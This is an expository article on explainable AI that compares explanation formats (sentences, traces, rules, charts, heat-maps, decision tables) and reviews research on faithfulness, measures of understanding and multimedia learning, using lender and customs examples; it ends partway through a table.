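# Text, pictures and heat-maps as explanations of AI systems, and how well people understand them

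## What an explanation shows and what it means to understand it

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems understandable to people. It matters most for machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs, without a programmer writing the rules. This process is called training, and it produces a model. For example, a model may take in a loan application and return a refusal, or take in a chest X-ray and return a diagnosis. Many models are neural networks, which consist of very large numbers of simple units that each produce a number, and a person cannot tell why the network gave an output just by reading those numbers.

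In this field, an explanation is information that should help someone understand how a model behaves or why it gave a certain output. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) distinguish five groups who want such information: a system's users, its developers, the people affected by its decisions, the organisations that deploy it and regulators. They found more than 100 publications in which researchers expected explanations to give these groups what they want, such as fairer systems or better-judged trust. Most of the researchers only asserted the benefit, and a minority had tested it.

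### Content and form

The content of an explanation is the information it carries, and its form is how that information is presented. The same content, such as "Missed payments added 12 points to the score", can appear as a sentence, a line in a log or a bar in a chart. Researchers often fail to separate the two. Langer and colleagues observe that computer scientists tend to classify explanations by presentation format or by the method that produced them, while philosophers and psychologists classify them by kind, such as causal or contrastive (why one thing happened and not another). *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) does separate content from format. This distinction matters when interpreting experiments. If one group gets a paragraph and another gets a picture, and the paragraph contains facts that the picture lacks, a difference in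 understanding may come from those facts rather than from the format.

Langer and colleagues sort the forms roughly into text and multimedia. The text forms are:

- Sentences, or natural-language explanations: reasons in ordinary prose, which may come from a template, from a language model or from the explained model itself.
- Extracted rules: if-then statements that a person or a program derives from the system.
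- Execution traces: records of the steps a system took in one run.
- Source code: the program itself.

The multimedia forms are:

- Charts, often with one bar for each attribution. An attribution is a number saying how much one part of the input contributed to an output, according to some method.
- Heat-maps: pictures that colour parts of an input or of a network by a number. The number may be an attribution or an activation, which is the value a unit inside a neural network produces for a given input. A heat-map that marks the important parts of an input is also called a saliency map.
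- Animations, which show a process or a change over time.

Other papers classify explanations differently. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vilone and Longo (2020) reviewed about 350 articles and listed rules, numbers, text, pictures and mixtures of these. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) adds interactive displays, in which the reader can change an input and see the result.

### One refusal in six versions

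Suppose a lender's model only multiplies an applicant's missed payments by 3, subtracts twice the number of years in the current job, and refuses any application that scores above 4. An applicant with four missed payments and two years in the job scores 12 − 4 = 8, so the lender refuses. The lender could explain the refusal in any of the following ways.

| Version | What the applicant receives | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
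|---|---|---|---|
| Source line | `refuse = 3 * missed_payments - 2 * years_in_job > 4` | How does the model treat any applicant? | Which figures it had for this one |
| Execution trace | missed payments = 4; years in job = 2; 3 × 4 = 12; 2 × 2 = 4; 12 − 4 = 8; 8 > 4; refuse | What steps led to this result? | Which change would have reversed it |
| Extracted rule | missed payments ≥ 3 and years ≤ 2 → refuse | Which range of applicants is certain of a refusal? | Refusals outside that range |
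| Bar chart | Two bars, +12 and −4 | How much did each fact count, and in which direction? | Where the cut-off lies |
| Sentence | "We refused mainly because of four missed payments. Two years in the job helped, but not enough." | Why did the lender refuse? | How much would have been enough |
| Counterfactual | "With two missed payments the score would have been 2, and we would have accepted." | What would have had to be different? | Other changes that would also have worked |

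The bar chart looks like this:

```
                     0
Missed payments      |████████████  +12
Years in job     ████|               −4
```

All six are accurate, but a reader can still draw wrong conclusions from most of them. The rule holds without exception, since the lowest score an applicant it covers can have is 9 − 4 = 5. But the lender also refuses an applicant with two missed payments and no time in the job, who scores 6. A reader who mistakes the rule for the lender's whole policy will predict that this applicant is accepted.

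The lender can choose between two counterfactuals. Two missed payments is the nearest figure that would have worked, because three would still have given a score of 5. Four years in the job would also have worked, because the score would have been 12 − 8 = 4, which is not above 4. The choice matters because an applicant cannot undo a missed payment but can wait two years.

The bars depend on a starting point, which here is zero. If the lender instead compared the applicant with a typical customer who has one missed payment and five years in the job, missed payments would contribute +9 and years in the job +6, so the same two years in the job would now count against the applicant. Both charts are correct, but they make different comparisons, which is why an attribution always needs the words "according to some method".

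The trace, the bars, the sentence and the counterfactual are local explanations because each concerns one output. The source line is a global explanation because it concerns the model's behaviour in general. The extracted rule covers a range of applicants but not all of them. Langer and colleagues note that global explanations are likely to be more complex and to require more background knowledge, while a local explanation may not represent how the system usually decides. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) raises the possibility that the two give different kinds of understanding, one of why a single thing happened and the other of the model as an object.

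A designer choosing a form of explanation can therefore start from the reader's question. *Questioning the AI* (2020) treats an explanation as an answer to a question and uses a bank of typical questions. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) lists the bank's categories, which include how the system works overall, why it gave this output, why not another, what if the input changed, how to get a different output ("how to be that") and how to keep the present one ("how to still be this"). The lender's counterfactual answers "how to be that". The extracted rule answers "how to still be this", because the refusal stands as long as the applicant stays inside the rule's range. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) turns the bank into a procedure in which designers first find out what users ask and then look up techniques that can answer those questions.

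European law already distinguishes between some of these versions. A mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the people responsible for such a decision must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data went into the decision and how. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could meet that standard, but merely handing over the algorithm does not. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* adds that the Court also thought a detailed step-by-step account insufficient. On that reading, the source line and the trace would both fail as explanations to a customer, and the counterfactual has the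 best chance of meeting the standard.

### True of the model, true of the case, convincing

The words "actually applied" add a requirement that choosing between text, pictures and heat-maps cannot meet. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process and plausible when it convinces people. An explanation can have one property without the other. Suppose a clerk at the lender writes, "We refused because the applicant's income is low." The explanation is plausible because most readers would accept it, but it is unfaithful because income is not among the model's inputs.

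The applicant's income may still be low. In *Fool Me Once?*, a study of explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) measure this kind of factual correctness separately. Three expert radiologists rated how clinically accurate the information in each explanation was, whether or not it described the model's own process. An explanation can also be faithful but factually wrong. If the applicant missed one payment but the lender's database records four, "the model refused because of four missed payments" describes the arithmetic faithfully but gets the applicant's history wrong. With the correct figure, the score would have been −1 and the applicant would have got the loan.

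Whether the output is right is a separate question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper on language models that explain their own answers, points out that a wrong answer can come with a faithful account of how the model reached it, which is useful because the account exposes the fault. For example, a model may have learned an accidental pattern in its training data. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, note that an accurate explanation of that pattern describes the model correctly but the task incorrectly. A convincing but unfaithful account can hide the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg give the case of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with reasons the judge takes to be the model's own. Plausible but unfaithful reasons may be the worst outcome in such a case.

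Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers judge only how plausible it is, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Good results with users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighted text had no bearing on the model's reasoning.

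The lender's explanations are easy to check against the source line. For a large neural network, researchers must rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and might capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also think demanding perfect faithfulness is a mistake. An explanation simplifies, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs, and it is more practical to ask how faithful it is, and for which model and inputs.

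### From information to understanding

A reader may not understand an explanation even when it is faithful, factually correct and well matched to their question. Langer and colleagues describe a chain in which an explanation method supplies information, the information helps a person understand the system, and that understanding helps them get what they wanted, such as a judgement on whether the system is fair. The person and the situation affect how well each step works. Technical detail can help an expert developer but hamper a novice, and people may understand less from the same information when they are under time pressure or have a heavy workload.

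This chain is a proposal assembled from earlier literature, and no experiment has tested it as a whole. It can help identify where an explanation failed. If the refused applicant still cannot tell whether the decision was fair, the method may have extracted the wrong information, the form may have obscured the relevant information, or the applicant may have lacked the background to use it. Even if the applicant understands the explanation, the lender's formula may be unfair. Langer and colleagues distinguish between being able to assess whether a system has a property and the system actually having it, and an explanation by itself often provides only the ability to assess.

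In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) examine how a person reads a displayed explanation. They divide the reading into three stages and name a property of the explanation that supports each one.

The first is perception, which means making out the parts, and it depends on legibility. Strong red against blue with sharp edges is legible, unlike pale yellow on white. With the lender's chart, perception means seeing two bars of different lengths on opposite sides of a line.

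Comprehension comes next and depends on readability, which is how easily a reader can process the content after seeing it. Labarta and colleagues contrast a decision tree of five layers or fewer with one of more than 20 nested branches. The larger tree may be legible but still overwhelm people because of its high cognitive load, the demand it makes on working memory. To comprehend the lender's chart, a reader must grasp that a bar to the right adds to a risk score and a bar to the left reduces it. A reader who assumes that longer bars to the right are good news has perceived the chart correctly but misunderstood what it means.

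In interpretation, the reader connects the display to the model and works out why the model produced this output. With the lender's chart, the reader concludes that the missed payments outweighed the time in the job. Labarta and colleagues call the property that supports this interpretability. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* that others often use the word as a synonym for explainability or transparency.

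The reader's goals direct their attention in the first stage. Familiarity with charts and colour scales matters for comprehension, and knowledge of the subject, the data and the model matters for interpretation. The scheme is a helpful checklist for designers but less reliable as a psychological theory. Labarta and colleagues concede that it assumes readers go through the stages in order, when they may go back and forth or guess, and that it suits static displays better than interactive ones. Their accompanying experiment varied only the colour scale of heat-maps.

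### Four things that studies call understanding

When a study reports that an explanation improved understanding, it may have measured any of several things. One is objective comprehension, which is how well people do on questions or tasks with right answers. For example, an applicant who has seen the lender's bar chart might be asked which of the two facts lowered the score.

Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output on an input. For example, a person might be asked whether the lender would accept someone with three missed payments and three years in the job. (It would, because 9 − 6 = 3.) For language models, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a variant called counterfactual simulatability, in which people use the model's own explanation to predict its behaviour. Prediction is a demanding test, but it does not capture everything people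 mean by understanding. Someone could apply the lender's formula with pencil and paper and get every case right without knowing why time in a job should matter to a lender. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes the general point that replicating a process does not imply understanding the phenomenon behind it.

People can often predict what an AI will do without being able to say what pattern it uses, as an experiment by Baer and colleagues shows. They gave 200 people wavy curves with highlighted regions and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each curve. Among the 51 who saw fully correct highlighting, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases. Afterwards, 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the AI used, nine named a wrong pattern, and two reported none. Some of them may have known more than they could put into words, since an abstract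 shape is hard to describe, so studies of understanding need to ask people both to predict the AI's classifications and to describe the pattern it uses.

Quality of reliance concerns what people do with a model's advice. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, define appropriate reliance as accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Counting how often people agree with the model cannot distinguish good reliance from over-reliance, so a study has to include cases where the model errs. Even then, good reliance is only indirect evidence of understanding, as the invented punctuation system shows.

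Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand, and it is the easiest of the four to collect. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 59% of the people shown fully correct highlighting agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and the group correctly predicted 69% of its decisions on average. Another group saw highlighting that overlapped by only 55% with the region that mattered. They correctly predicted 52.5% of the decisions, where guessing would give 50%, yet 37% of them still agreed that they understood. Low ratings can also mislead. Cau and Spano had 288 people decide on loan applications with different kinds of help, and counterfactual explanations made their decisions more accurate even though people found them less understandable. Preference is also an unreliable guide, because people may prefer a type of explanation that makes them more likely to misread the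 AI, as Kayser and colleagues note.

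## What research on learning says about words, pictures and animation

Educational psychologists have compared words with pictures for decades, mostly in lessons about how things such as pumps and thunderstorms work. Their experiments are relevant to AI explanations because they measure comprehension objectively. Typically, two groups receive the same lesson in different forms and then take the same test. *The Past, Present, and Future of the Cognitive Theory of Multimedia Learning* (Mayer, 2024) draws on more than 200 such experiments by Mayer's research group. Mayer favours transfer tests, in which people must use what they have learned in a new situation. After a lesson on bicycle pumps, for example, they might have to work out what could be wrong with a pump that lets out no air.

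### Why a picture can help

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, asked why a diagram can make a problem easier even when it contains no more information than a written description. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in either one from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if any conclusion a reader can draw quickly and easily from one can be drawn just as quickly and easily from the other. A text and a diagram can be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent.

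Text presents facts in sequence, so a reader who needs two facts from distant sentences has to hold one in mind while searching for the other. A diagram arranges facts by location, so it can place the facts a reader needs together next to each other.

Larkin and Simon worked through a problem in which two weights hang balanced from ropes and three pulleys, and the solver must find the second weight from the first. The solution takes seven steps. The first weight is 1, so the rope holding it carries 1, so the rope on the other side of the same pulley also carries 1, and so on until the second weight comes out at 5. Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of simple statements and counted 138 checks that a solver reading down the list would have to make. The last step alone took 31, because the solver has to find the two ropes that hold the second weight and then make sure that no other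 rope does. With a diagram, the same seven steps need very little search, because each step uses ropes and pulleys that touch.

Diagrams also show things that a text leaves the reader to work out. For example, a line that crosses two parallel lines creates eight angles, which are all visible in a drawing but absent from a sentence that describes only the lines. Larkin and Simon think diagrams help more by making such features easier to recognize than by reducing search. In their geometry problem, the reasoning takes four inferences with or without a diagram.

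They calculated their figures without observing people. The count of 138 depends on the reading strategy they assumed, and they treat whatever the eye picks up from a diagram as effortless. They also warn that a diagram helps only people who know how to use it. Physics students who have not learned to draw conclusions from diagrams may find them largely useless.

For the lender's refusal, a chart saves the reader almost no searching because there are only two facts to compare. If the model used 30 facts, someone reading the execution trace would have to go through 30 lines to find the fact that raised the score most. In a bar chart sorted by size, that fact would be the top bar.

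Psychologist Allan Paivio's dual coding theory offers another reason to add pictures. As Clark and Paivio (1991) describe it, people have a verbal system for language and a nonverbal system for images, sounds and actions. The two systems are connected, so the word "pump" can call up an image of a pump, and vice versa. Someone who has stored both the word and the image has two ways to recall the idea.

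Mayer combined this theory with research on working memory. In Mayer's account, people have one channel for words and another for pictures, and each can handle only a few pieces of information at a time. Learning also takes effort, because people have to select what matters, organise it and connect it with what they already know. Printed words compete with any picture beside them because both come in through the eyes, whereas speech comes in through the ears.

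Cognitive load theory is about the limits of working memory. Noetel, Griffith and colleagues (2022), in *Multimedia Design for Learning*, explain that the load depends on how many connected elements a person must keep in mind at once. Foreign flags impose little load because a student can learn each one separately. The lymphatic system imposes more because the student has to understand how the spleen, the lymph nodes and other parts work together. This intrinsic load comes from the subject itself. Extraneous load comes from how the subject is presented, so a designer can reduce it without removing any content that matters.

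### What the experiments found

Researchers usually report these results as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The average person in the better group outscores about 58% of the other group when the effect size is 0.2, about 69% when it is 0.5, and about 84% when it is 1.0.

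Mayer lists 15 design principles with an effect size for each. These seven matter most for explanations that combine words and pictures:

| Principle | What the experiments compare | Effect size | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimedia | Words and pictures against words alone | 1.35 | 13 |
| Temporal contiguity | Words and matching pictures together against one after the other | 1.31 | 8 |
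| Modality | Pictures with spoken words against pictures with printed words | 1.00 | 19 |
| Coherence | A lesson without irrelevant material against the same lesson with it | 0.86 | 19 |
| Spatial contiguity | Words near the matching part of the picture against words far from it | 0.82 | 9 |
| Signalling | A lesson with cues to the essential material against one without cues | 0.69 | 16 |
| Redundancy | Pictures with speech against pictures with speech and the same words in print | 0.10 | 12 |

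These effect sizes are probably too high. Noetel and colleagues object that Mayer's earlier list, from 2008, used the median from one laboratory's studies and did not search for studies by others. *A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research* pooled 591 effects from 181 of Mayer's studies and found an overall effect of 0.37. Mayer's 15 figures average twice that, 0.74, when weighted by the number of tests. The comparison is rough because the meta-analysis also included tests of factual knowledge.

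The direction of most of the effects is better established. Noetel and colleagues combined 29 reviews covering 1,189 studies and more than 78,000 people. They found benefits for 11 design principles, and the benefits of signalling and of placing related words and pictures together were among the strongest.

**Words and pictures compared with words alone.** In a typical experiment, one group hears how a bicycle pump works and another hears the same words while watching the pump in action. The second group does better on transfer questions. However, the picture also adds information, since it shows where the valves are and how they move. The result therefore supports adding a useful picture to a text, but it does not show that a picture alone would work better than a text alone.

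Mayer describes a lesson on how lightning forms, in which people learn more from an animation when the commentary is spoken than when the same words appear as captions. Mayer's explanation is that the captions and the animation together overload the visual channel. Cognitive load theorists say that connecting printed words with a picture takes more effort than connecting speech with it.

*The Modality Principle in Multimedia Learning* (Stiller, 2007) reports studies in which the advantage of speech over written text disappeared or reversed. One likely reason is pace. Noetel and colleagues found that good design matters more when the lesson sets the pace, as in a lecture, than when people set their own. Someone studying a chart and a paragraph about a loan refusal can reread the paragraph, so replacing it with a recording may not help.

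Memory researchers use the name "modality effect" for a different finding. When people hear a list of words and repeat it immediately, they remember the last few words better than people who read the list. These experiments use no pictures and test memory over a few seconds, so they are no guide to whether a chart needs spoken commentary.

**Split attention.** People have to split their attention when a picture and the words that explain it are in different places. In experiments on spatial contiguity, people who get a lesson with each piece of text next to the part of the illustration it describes learn more than people who get the same text farther away. A designer can apply this finding by labelling the parts of an image directly instead of using a legend. On the lender's chart, "Missed payments" should be beside its bar so that the reader doesn't have to look back and forth between the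 bars and a colour key.

**Redundancy.** Mayer advises against adding printed words to pictures and narration in a fast-paced lesson, but the effect size behind this advice is very small, at 0.10. *Verbal Redundancy in Multimedia Learning Environments* (2012), a meta-analysis of 57 studies by Adesope and Nesbit, found that people learned slightly more from the same words in speech and print than from either alone, with an average effect size of 0.15. Adding print to speech helped, but adding speech to print did not. Clinton-Lisell pooled 30 studies of people who listened to a text while reading it and found only a trivial benefit. All these experiments repeated the same words, so they give little guidance on adding a sentence to an AI system's chart, since the sentence may tell readers something they would not have worked out from the chart.

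Psychologists call attractive but irrelevant material "seductive detail". A lesson on how lightning forms might include background music or a story about someone struck by lightning. People who get this extra material learn less about how lightning forms, and cognitive load theorists argue that it takes up working memory they need for the explanation. Removing seductive detail had one of the largest effects in the meta-analysis of Mayer's studies. In an AI explanation, a drawing of a glowing brain beside the lender's chart would not help explain the refusal and could distract the applicant from the bars.

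### Does animation help?

In *Animation*, Tversky, Morrison and Bétrancourt (2002) examined studies in which animations worked better than still pictures and found that the comparisons were unequal. The animations carried more information, or they were interactive and the pictures were not. For example, an animation of a pump may show a valve opening halfway through the stroke, while the still pictures show only the start and the end. The animation's advantage could then come from showing that extra step rather than from its motion. Tversky and her colleagues still accept in principle that animation is a natural way to explain change over time, since they think a graphic should match the structure of the idea it conveys.

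They also argue that viewers must be able to take in what a graphic shows, and that many animations are too complex or too fast for this. People often think of a continuous event as a series of separate steps, which a row of still pictures can show. On this argument, an animation of an AI agent at work might have no advantage over a row of screenshots, because the agent's actions are already separate steps.

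Later meta-analyses found a modest advantage for animation:

| Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Average advantage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Höffler and Leutner (2007) | 76, from 26 studies | 0.37 | 0.25 to 0.49 |
| Berney and Bétrancourt (2016) | 140, from 61 studies | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.33 |

Results vary widely around these averages. In *Instructional animation versus static pictures*, Höffler and Leutner (2007) found an advantage of 1.06 when people were learning a physical procedure, where an animation can show the movement they have to make. Few AI explanations teach physical procedures. In *Does animation enhance learning?*, Berney and Bétrancourt (2016) found an advantage of 0.34 for animations with spoken commentary and 0.88 for lessons without text. The advantage may be larger without text because text describes the movement to both groups, leaving the animation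 less to add.

Averaging the results does not answer the objection of Tversky, Morrison and Bétrancourt, because if the animations in many of the studies carried extra information, the average includes the benefit of that information. Newer evidence is also mixed. Noetel and colleagues count animation among the design choices with robust support, but the meta-analysis of Mayer's studies found that animation had less consistent effects than text with diagrams.

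Learning and the Brain's *Do Animations Improve Learning?* discusses experiments in which Mayer, Hegarty and colleagues (2005) compared narrated animations with printed illustrations and text. The printed version did at least as well, even though the animations had the advantages of movement and speech. This may be because people could study the printed version at their own speed.

### When help for beginners hinders experts

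Design advice also depends on how much the reader already knows. Support that helps a beginner can be useless or even harmful to someone who knows the subject well, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Noetel and colleagues give the example of a picture of the brain with its regions labelled. The labels may make the picture clearer for junior doctors but distract senior doctors, who already know the regions. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains the effect in terms of working memory. Beginners need outside support because they have little knowledge to organise what they see. Experts have that knowledge, so support that repeats it gives them extra material to process.

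Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (2007) reviewed research on the effect going back to the mid-1990s. A recent meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues covers 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, the meta-analysis confirms that students with little prior knowledge learn more with more support, while students who know more do better with less.

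Readers of an AI explanation can be experts in its subject or in AI. A radiologist knows how to read an X-ray but may never have seen a saliency map. Labels on the ribs would be clutter to her, but a note on what the colours mean could be essential. A machine-learning engineer might need the labels but not the note. Letting readers show or hide each kind of help is one way to serve both, although the studies of expertise reversal tested lessons, not displays of this kind.

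### Do brain images make weak explanations convincing?

A picture could also make an explanation more persuasive without making it clearer. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, tested this with articles about brain research. Some of the articles contained bad reasoning, such as one that concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing mathematics activate the same part of the brain. In three experiments, people rated the scientific reasoning more highly when an article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart, a different kind of map of brain activity or no picture.

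Michael, Newman and colleagues tried to build on this well-known finding and failed, so they ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people (*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, 2013). They combined their results with the original data and found that the brain image had little or no effect on whether people believed the article.

The replications did not settle every question, because they used material like that of McCabe and Castel's third experiment, a news story about using brain scans to detect lies, rather than the articles with obviously bad reasoning. BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013) suggests that a picture may have added nothing because the story already contained persuasive language about the brain. When Michael and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on such language, they again found that irrelevant neuroscience made poor explanations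 more convincing.

Research on brain images gives little reason to think that a heat-map on an X-ray will persuade people because it looks much like a brain scan. It gives more reason to worry about technical-sounding words, which can accompany an AI explanation in any form.

### What may not transfer to AI explanations

Most of this research involved beginners learning simple material. *Domain Structure and Complexity in the Cognitive Theory of Multimedia Learning* (2026) reviewed 223 experimental tests behind Mayer's theory and found that 96% used novices and 87% taught simple content. None dealt with an ill-structured subject, one without clear rules or settled answers. Doctors who weigh a model's diagnosis against a patient's history, and judges who consider a prediction of reoffending, are experts working on that kind of problem.

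A more important difference is that the lessons were true. Someone learning how lightning forms only has to absorb the lesson, which a better design makes easier, but someone reading an AI explanation must also judge whether the model is wrong. If the lender's record of missed payments is wrong, a well-labelled chart will still make it easier to see that missed payments caused the refusal. The applicant may then spot the error, but a lender's employee who does not know the applicant's history may become more confident in a wrong decision. Tests of how well people learned a true lesson cannot show which effect is stronger.

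Signalling has a similar limitation. When a teacher circles part of a diagram, the circle marks something the teacher knows is important. A saliency map also directs attention, but to what some method calculated was important to the model. If the model relied on the wrong part of an X-ray, a faithful map will highlight that part, and a doctor who treats the colours as a teacher's cue may overlook the disease elsewhere in the image.

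The closest research on learning concerns worked examples that contain mistakes. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) combined 177 effects from 42 papers. People learned more from wrong examples when they received an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. A teacher can provide that help because they chose the mistake and know the right answer. AI users often have no one to point out the mistake, and the explanation on the screen usually gives reasons for the output even when the output is wrong.

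## Rules, decision trees and source code

Rules, decision trees and programs give people something they can check. A reader can work through one with a new case, get an answer and compare it with the model's output. Suppose a customs office uses a neural network to decide which parcels its officers should open. Three rules might describe most of the network's decisions:

- new sender and over 5 kg → inspect
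- known sender with an earlier seizure → inspect
- anything else → let through

The same logic fits into a decision tree, which starts with one question and branches with each answer:

```
New sender?
├─ yes: Over 5 kg?
│       ├─ yes: inspect
│       └─ no:  let through
└─ no:  Earlier seizure?
        ├─ yes: inspect
        └─ no:  let through
```

It also fits into a decision table, where each row is one combination of facts and a dash marks a fact that makes no difference:

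| Sender | Over 5 kg | Earlier seizure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Yes | – | Inspect |
| New | No | – | Let through |
| Known | – | Yes | Inspect |
| Known | – | No | Let through |

### Extracting rules from a black box

A black box is a model whose inner workings people cannot read. The customs office can still extract rules from one by watching what it does. Vilone and Longo describe the goal as rules that people can easily interpret and that keep some of the trained model's accuracy. One common way takes five steps:

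1. Collect a varied set of inputs, such as the records of several thousand past parcels.
2. Run the network on each record and note its decision, even when that decision was wrong.
3. Fit a decision tree to those decisions. The fitting algorithm tries many possible questions, such as "Over 4 kg?" and "Over 5 kg?", and keeps the one that best separates the parcels the network would inspect from the rest. It does the same within each resulting group and stops while the tree is still small enough to read.
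4. Turn each path through the tree into a rule.
5. Compare the tree with the network on parcels that played no part in the fitting.

Explaining a single decision requires finding only one condition. The search starts from the parcel in question, fixes some of its facts and varies the others, then fixes more until the network almost always gives the same answer. Anchors, a method that Delaunay (2024) tries to improve in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, produces local rules of this kind.

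A rule's coverage is the share of cases to which it applies. Its fidelity is the share of those cases in which it gives the same output as the model.

Suppose the office tests its rules on 1,000 new parcels, of which the network would inspect 200. If 100 parcels come from new senders and weigh over 5 kg, the first rule's coverage is 100/1,000, or 10%. If the network would inspect 90 of those 100, the rule's fidelity is 90%. Adding a condition often raises fidelity but lowers coverage. If 40 of the 100 parcels also have a declared value under €20, and the network would inspect all 40, adding that condition raises the rule's fidelity to 100% but lowers its coverage to 4%.

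The tree gives an answer for every parcel, so its coverage is 100%. Its fidelity comes from counting agreements:

| | Network inspects | Network lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree inspects | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| Tree lets through | 50 | 780 | 830 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The tree and the network agree on 150 + 780 = 930 parcels, so the tree's fidelity is 93%. But even a tree that let every parcel through would score 80%, because the network lets 80% of parcels through. The tree picks out only 150 of the 200 parcels that the network would inspect, or 75%. If people mainly want to know why officers opened their parcels, 75% is the more useful figure.

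Accuracy, unlike fidelity, compares a decision with the truth, here what officers find in the parcel. Rules with high fidelity can still give the wrong reason for the network's decisions. For example, the network might be responding to certain postcodes where many new senders happen to live. The rules would then match most of its decisions, but they would stop matching if new senders started to come from elsewhere.

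### When the rules are the model

The office could avoid this problem by letting the rules make the decisions. Some AI systems were built this way, such as MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s. An algorithm can also learn the rules from data. *Discovering predictive rule lists with CLASSY* presents one that learns a rule list, an ordered series of rules in which the first one that fits decides the output. Such a list has perfect fidelity because it does not approximate another model. It can still make bad decisions, and it may be less accurate than a neural network if the data contain patterns that a short list cannot express.

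A model made of rules can be hard to read. The CLASSY paper counts rule lists as interpretable only if they have reasonably few rules. Their order also takes effort to follow, since the fifth rule applies only when the first four do not. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people described parts of a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from an unordered rule set than from a rule list.

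Unordered rules can conflict, however. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports that well-known toolkits produce rule-based models with flaws of this sort. Suppose one rule sends every parcel over 5 kg for inspection and another lets through every parcel from a known sender. To predict what happens to a 6 kg parcel from a known sender, a reader must know how the software resolves the conflict.

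### Tables, trees and rules compared

The same rules can be laid out in different ways. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004) took rules that an algorithm had extracted from credit-scoring neural networks and redrew them as tables and as tree-like diagrams whose branches can rejoin. They then compared how compact the tables and diagrams were.

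Some of the same researchers later tested layouts on people. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) measured how accurately, quickly and confidently people solved problems using decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules. An oblique rule combines several facts in one weighted sum, as the lender's source line does with missed payments and years in the job. People were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, and also voted them the easiest to use.

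Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) also report in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* that larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident. Checking a general statement against the model was much harder than classifying a single case. The experiment gave only limited support to the idea that the best layout depends on the task.

Tables may have done well because each fact has its own column, so readers know where to look. This advantage probably shrinks as the model grows. A table for ten yes-or-no facts can need up to 1,024 rows unless many can be merged, whereas a tree can leave out facts that don't matter on a given branch. However, trees sometimes have to repeat the same questions on several branches.

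The participants were students with little experience of such models, and other studies had different results. Piltaver and colleagues describe one that found trees easier to understand than rules, and Lage and colleagues mention another in which people preferred trees to tables in games. The evidence favours tables for small models and inexperienced readers, but there is too little of it to support a general ranking.

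A tree's total size can also be a poor guide to how hard it is to use. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) reports a survey of 98 questions about trees with 69 participants. The depth of the answer in the tree mattered most. A large tree may therefore be manageable if most readers need only a short path through it.

### What slows readers down

Lage and colleagues measured which kinds of complexity make a rule set slow to use. They invented an AI system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge, and wrote its rules by hand. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference.

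| What the researchers varied | Range | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the rule set | 2 to 10 | 1.2 seconds per line | 1.0 second per line |
| Terms in each output | 2 or 5 | 2.4 seconds per term | 1.6 seconds per term |
| New concepts | 1 to 5 | 6.0 seconds per concept | 5.9 seconds per concept |
| Appearances of each condition | 2 to 5 | 1.9 seconds (not significant) | 0.9 seconds (not significant) |

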